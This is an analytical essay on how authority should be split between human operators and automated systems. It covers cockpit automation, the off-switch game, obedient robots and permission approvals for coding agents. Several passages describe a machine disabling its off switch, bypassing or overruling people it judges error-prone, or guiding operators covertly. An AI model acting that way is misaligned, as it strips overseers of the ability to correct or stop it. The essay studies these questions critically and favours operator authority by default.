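Mercier and colleagues ended their 2010 paper by calling for ways to influence operators without disturbing them, and gave "subliminal" guidance as an example. Tessier and Dehais repeated the suggestion two years later. Neither paper specifies how such guidance would work.

The case for subtle cues is strongest in an emergency. An overloaded pilot may not have time to read an explanation, and an obvious interruption may make the pilot fly worse. If a barely noticeable cue could direct the pilot's eyes to the altimeter, it might prevent a crash with little downside.

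One recent experiment offers limited evidence that a machine can influence its operator. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most with military training, protected a simulated convoy using several large screens. If an eye tracker showed that a student had missed an important event for three seconds, a message or a blinking box appeared. The students scored significantly higher with these cues, and 88 per cent reported not noticing them.

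The improvement appeared only among students who had the cues in their second session. We would expect this if practice and the cues helped by similar amounts, since the two effects would cancel out for students who had the cues first. It is less clear that the cues worked unconsciously. They were ordinary visible messages, and some students described in interviews reading and acting on them.

The same laboratory's next experiment, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), compared visual cues with the same cues accompanied by a beep and a spoken message. In a regression analysis of 35 participants, adding sound predicted significantly better performance. Sound can reach an operator who is facing another screen, so an easily noticed cue may be more useful than a discreet one.

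Covert guidance also raises a problem of consent. Pilots could agree to it in advance for emergencies, much as F-16 pilots know that their aircraft may pull up by itself, but general agreement would not let them judge a particular case. The two participants who thought the robot's battery would last could weigh the message against their own estimate, which they could not have done if the guidance had been hidden.

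Hidden guidance could also damage trust in the display. A pilot who learns that the instruments sometimes change to influence them may start to doubt genuine changes. Pilots would also find it hard to learn when to trust such a system. As Srinivasan and Elmqvist point out, if a system prevents tunnelling before it starts, the user never sees evidence that it helped.

The most serious objection is that the machine may be wrong. Mistakes cause problems even when operators can see them. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a survey of 26 air traffic controllers who had experienced false collision alerts, 73 per cent reported a higher workload and 38 per cent reported reduced situation awareness. But controllers can at least recognise a false alert and report it. If the robot's battery sensor were faulty, an operator who read the message could question it. Covert guidance might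 bring the robot home without anyone learning that the sensor had failed.

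## Who should have the last word when the machine may misread the operator?

The operator should have the last word by default. A machine should have it only in emergencies that its designers can define in advance and that leave a person too little time to decide. To override the operator in other cases, the machine would need an accurate estimate of how likely the operator is to be wrong, and acting on a poor estimate can do more harm than always deferring.

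### Human-centred automation

Charles Billings and David Woods argued for human-centred automation, the principle that a person must remain the final authority over the machine. One reason is that computers fail because of faulty hardware, software or data, as Toshiyuki Inagaki points out in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). Another is that designers cannot foresee every situation.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's scale of automation has ten levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the person. Inagaki considers automation human-centred only up to level 5, because from level 6 upwards the computer can act without the person's agreement.

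William Rouse objected in 1988 that operators need help most when they are overloaded, and that an operator with enough spare attention to instruct an automatic aid could probably manage without it. The laboratory results that Inagaki reviews are mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to switch on the automation. In others, the computer's decision seemed better when the workload changed abruptly, and tired participants tended not to switch on automation that would have helped them.

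Accidents can support either side. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after their collision-avoidance systems advised one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both crews descended. Following the systems' advice would have prevented the collision. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot trying to land accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing. The autopilot countered the pilot's attempts to descend as if they were a disturbance, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. An autopilot that gave way to the pilot might have prevented the crash.

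### Who should reject a take-off?

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that authority should depend on the situation, the time available and the operator's skill. An airline pilot has 15 to 35 seconds between a collision-avoidance instruction and the other aircraft's closest approach. A car driver may have only a few seconds after a collision warning, and much less training.

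Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, and continue otherwise. The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, interpret it, decide and start braking. An airliner travelling at 70 metres per second covers 140 metres of runway in two seconds.

Inagaki's mathematical model compares the expected loss under each choice of authority once an alert has sounded. It assumes that:

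- the sensor sometimes gives a false alert
- the pilot may misread the situation, or hesitate because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure
- wrong and late decisions both have costs, which depend on the situation.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Suppose one alert in ten is false and the computer always stops in response to an alert. The pilot hesitates one time in five and is otherwise right. At low speed, a needless stop is a loss of 10 and hesitation is a loss of 1, so the computer's expected loss is 1 and the pilot's is 0.2. Near V1, a needless stop is a loss of 50 and hesitation is a loss of 100, so the computer's expected loss is 5 and the pilot's is 20. The computer would have the lower expected loss near V1 until 40 per cent of alerts were false.

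Inagaki proved that, in the full model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it at speeds well below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

Designers could instead make the pilot's decision easier. Pilots must interpret "Engine failure" as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the display could save them a step by showing "Abort" or "Go". Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999 and found that the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did.

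The model requires an estimate of how often pilots hesitate, but this is an average for one well-defined event, which researchers can measure in a simulator. The computer does not have to determine whether a particular pilot is confused. Inagaki also suggests that operators approve such emergency actions in advance, which partly reconciles the computer's authority with the human-centred principle.

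### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of the question, in which a machine does not know whether its planned action is good for the person it serves. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person, who knows the action's value.

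If the person is perfectly rational, deferring to them is never worse than the other options, because they will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. This holds even if the machine is almost certain that the action is good. But if the person makes mistakes, the machine has to compare their errors with its own.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

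0.6·(1 − e)·10 − 0.4·e·10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is therefore better when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, the machine should defer when e is below 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine. A machine that is 95 per cent sure of its action should defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

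The machine has to estimate e, and the estimate may be wrong:

| Person's true error rate | Machine's estimate | Machine's choice | Average result | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Defers | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 50% | Acts | 2 | 5 |
| 30% | 50% | Acts | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 10% | Defers | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, overestimating the person's errors loses 3 points and leads the machine to do something harmful 40 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if it had deferred. Underestimating the errors, as in the last row, loses 1 point.

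Wrongly deferring can sometimes lose more points than wrongly acting. If the person is never worse than a coin toss, this can happen once p exceeds 0.75, because wrongly acting loses up to 10(1 − p) points and wrongly deferring up to 10p − 5. But a machine that wrongly acts also never receives the person's verdict, so it has no chance to correct an estimate of e that was too high.

### How people make mistakes

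Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse the case in which the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring is then

gain = σ²·(average responsiveness) − |μ|·P(correction)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The gain grows with the machine's uncertainty and shrinks if the person's decisions depend little on the action's value. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler does not, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

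Designers could get a machine to defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

They model human error with the noisy rationality described earlier, which is convenient but doubtful for emergencies. The person makes the wrong decision with probability 1/(1 + e^(|U|/β)). U is the action's value, e is the mathematical constant and, unlike before, a higher β means a less rational person. With β at 5, the person errs 45 per cent of the time when 1 point is at stake but only 12 per cent when 10 points are. But in the robot and cockpit experiments above, trained people made serious mistakes when the stakes were high.

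Later work considers people who are not perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which the machine cannot always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine estimates the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. This uncertainty is not sufficient, because the machine in the example above is far from certain but still bypasses anyone it expects to err more than 40 per cent of the time.

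Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

### Obedience under a wrong model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and some of them studied those effects the following year. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot can follow each order literally, or infer what the person wants from all the orders so far and do what seems best.

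If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better than the orders by inferring what the person wants, but this requires it to sometimes disobey. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes only distance and battery use, but its operator also wants to keep it off a newly painted floor. If the operator orders a detour that is longer and uses more battery, nothing in the model can justify it, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and drives over the paint.

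Irrelevant features did much less harm than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

A robot that acts on the preferences that make the person's orders most likely will choose the same actions however rational it assumes the person is, because changing that assumption only rescales the inferred preferences. A wrong estimate of rationality may change the actions of a robot that also uses prior beliefs about the preferences, which is the best method when the model is correct. This result assumes that people's mistakes follow the noisy pattern in the model. Work on goal inference has found that assuming the wrong kind of mistake can be much more harmful than a wrong estimate of rationality.

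Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that uses the most likely preferences should obey almost any single order, because it can nearly always find some preferences that justify it. The robot can therefore start with a trial period in which it obeys every order and calculates whether it would have obeyed each one if that had been the only order. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should continue to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, simulated robots with missing features did better than before, and robots with a complete model did as well in the end.

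This is a useful safeguard, but ten ordinary orders may not reveal a feature that matters only in an emergency. The simulations also treated every order as a separate problem, but an operator's order often makes sense only as a step towards a later goal.

### When should an AI agent return control?

Software agents based on language models now face similar choices when they edit files, run commands or send messages for a user. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* lists the options as acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. An assistant might reschedule a routine appointment by itself but ask before cancelling an important meeting. The paper notes that research on adjustable autonomy addressed these problems long ago. It warns that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision to someone does not help if they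 lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

One approach monitors the agent's mistakes instead of the person's. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that an agent's errors tend to cluster, perhaps because the agent bases later steps on an earlier mistake. In their exploratory analysis of records from agents doing coding and other multi-step tasks, models that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than models that did not.

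They represent the error rate at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_k)

where μ is the background rate and each earlier error, at time t_k, adds an amount φ that fades with time. If each error causes n further errors on average, and those cause more in turn, every background error leads to a total of 1/(1 − n). The total is 2 when n is 0.5, and 4 when n is 0.75. A takeover that breaks the chain early can therefore prevent several errors.

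Yan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to decide when to switch between human and AI control. It scored better than always leaving the same side in control. When the AI started in control, the share of time the human was in control rose from 0.9 per cent to 74 per cent as errors became three times as likely to trigger others. When human work became more expensive, the human's share fell from 76 to 14 per cent.

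The model assumes that the human is reliable but burdensome to involve, that checking reduces the spread of errors, and that the supervisor learns of errors immediately. The first assumption resembles the "infallible resort" that Tessier and Dehais criticised. If the human who takes over is confused, or approves whatever the agent proposes, more human control might not reduce errors.

### Do approvals show judgement or habit?

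Companies that make coding agents can record how often users approve or stop an action. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, so these records may not show how reliable users are.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. However, like the override rates discussed earlier, the approval rate is weak evidence of how attentive users are unless we know how often the machine was wrong. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent.

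Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because everyone who approved the command made a mistake. It still calls for some caution, because Anthropic was arguing for making the automated check the default in its own product, and the testers, working in a test environment, had no code of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own projects, but the decline during a session is harder to explain this way.

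The same users are less accepting of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, and users see fewer of them. Plans may also be wrong more often, so the figure does not prove that users examine them more carefully. But the results suggest that a person's error rate depends on what the machine asks and how often. The off-switch game leaves this out. It assumes that asking does no harm, whereas in practice each routine request may make the next answer less reliable.

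Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make its effects clear, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

Experience changes behaviour in two directions. Blockchain News, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, gives these figures for Claude Code:

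| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users also interrupt more, so the approval figures alone don't show that they have stopped paying attention. Instead of approving each step, they may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Part of the change may also come from the default settings. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, Claude Code then required manual approval by default, so users had to turn it off if they wanted more independence. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

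Code review shows a similar ambiguity. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

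Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But justified trust would produce the same pattern, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers did not measure code quality directly and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Planting known errors in some of the changes, as Anthropic did with commands, would help distinguish the two explanations.

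An agent that learns from a user's approvals could misread them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

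Automated checks have trouble with the same distinction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the check missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented. Such a check can therefore be far more attentive than a tired user and still misread what the user wants.

### Three ways to assign the last word

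The main arrangements depend on different assumptions and fail in different ways:

| Arrangement | What has to be true | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The operator always has priority | The operator notices the problem, understands it and responds in time | An inattentive operator approves a harmful action, or a confused one overrides a correct machine |
| The machine acts unless the operator responds in time | Designers can define the emergency, and the machine's information is correct | The machine acts on a false reading while the operator is still working out what is wrong |
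| Authority depends on an estimate of the operator | The machine can estimate how likely this operator is to be wrong about this decision | The machine overrules an operator who is right |

The first two arrangements often differ in what the machine does when the operator says nothing. Suppose the operator in the earlier example errs 10 per cent of the time and answers in time in only half of cases. The average result is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if the machine treats silence as a refusal, and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 if it treats silence as consent. But if the action is good with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, these averages fall to 1.5 and 0.5, so treating silence as a refusal is better.

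Silence should therefore count as consent only when the action is likely to do more good than harm. This is clearly so when an F-16 is seconds from the ground and the pilot has not reacted. Inagaki gives another case, an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali in 1995. The pilots had applied full thrust to climb but forgotten to retract the speed brakes. Hardly any pilot would want both at once, so a machine could safely have retracted the brakes without asking. An agent that proposes to delete files has no such assurance, so it should wait for an answer.

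Letting authority depend on an estimate of the operator's reliability seems best in theory, because it could protect competent operators from interference and confused ones from their own mistakes. The benefit depends heavily on how accurate the estimate is. Suppose 80 per cent of operators err 10 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent are confused and err half the time. With the original action, always deferring yields 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A machine that identified the confused operators perfectly and acted without them would get 4.4.

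If the machine always followed a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time, about as accurate as the workload classifier described earlier, the result would fall to about 3.4, because most of the operators it overruled would be competent. A machine that took the detector's errors into account would ignore it and always defer to the operator. In this example, the detector would have to be right more than 92 per cent of the time to justify overruling an operator.

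A machine can still use a less accurate estimate to decide when to ask the operator and how much to explain. Asking a competent operator at an inconvenient moment wastes a little of their time, but they can still refuse.
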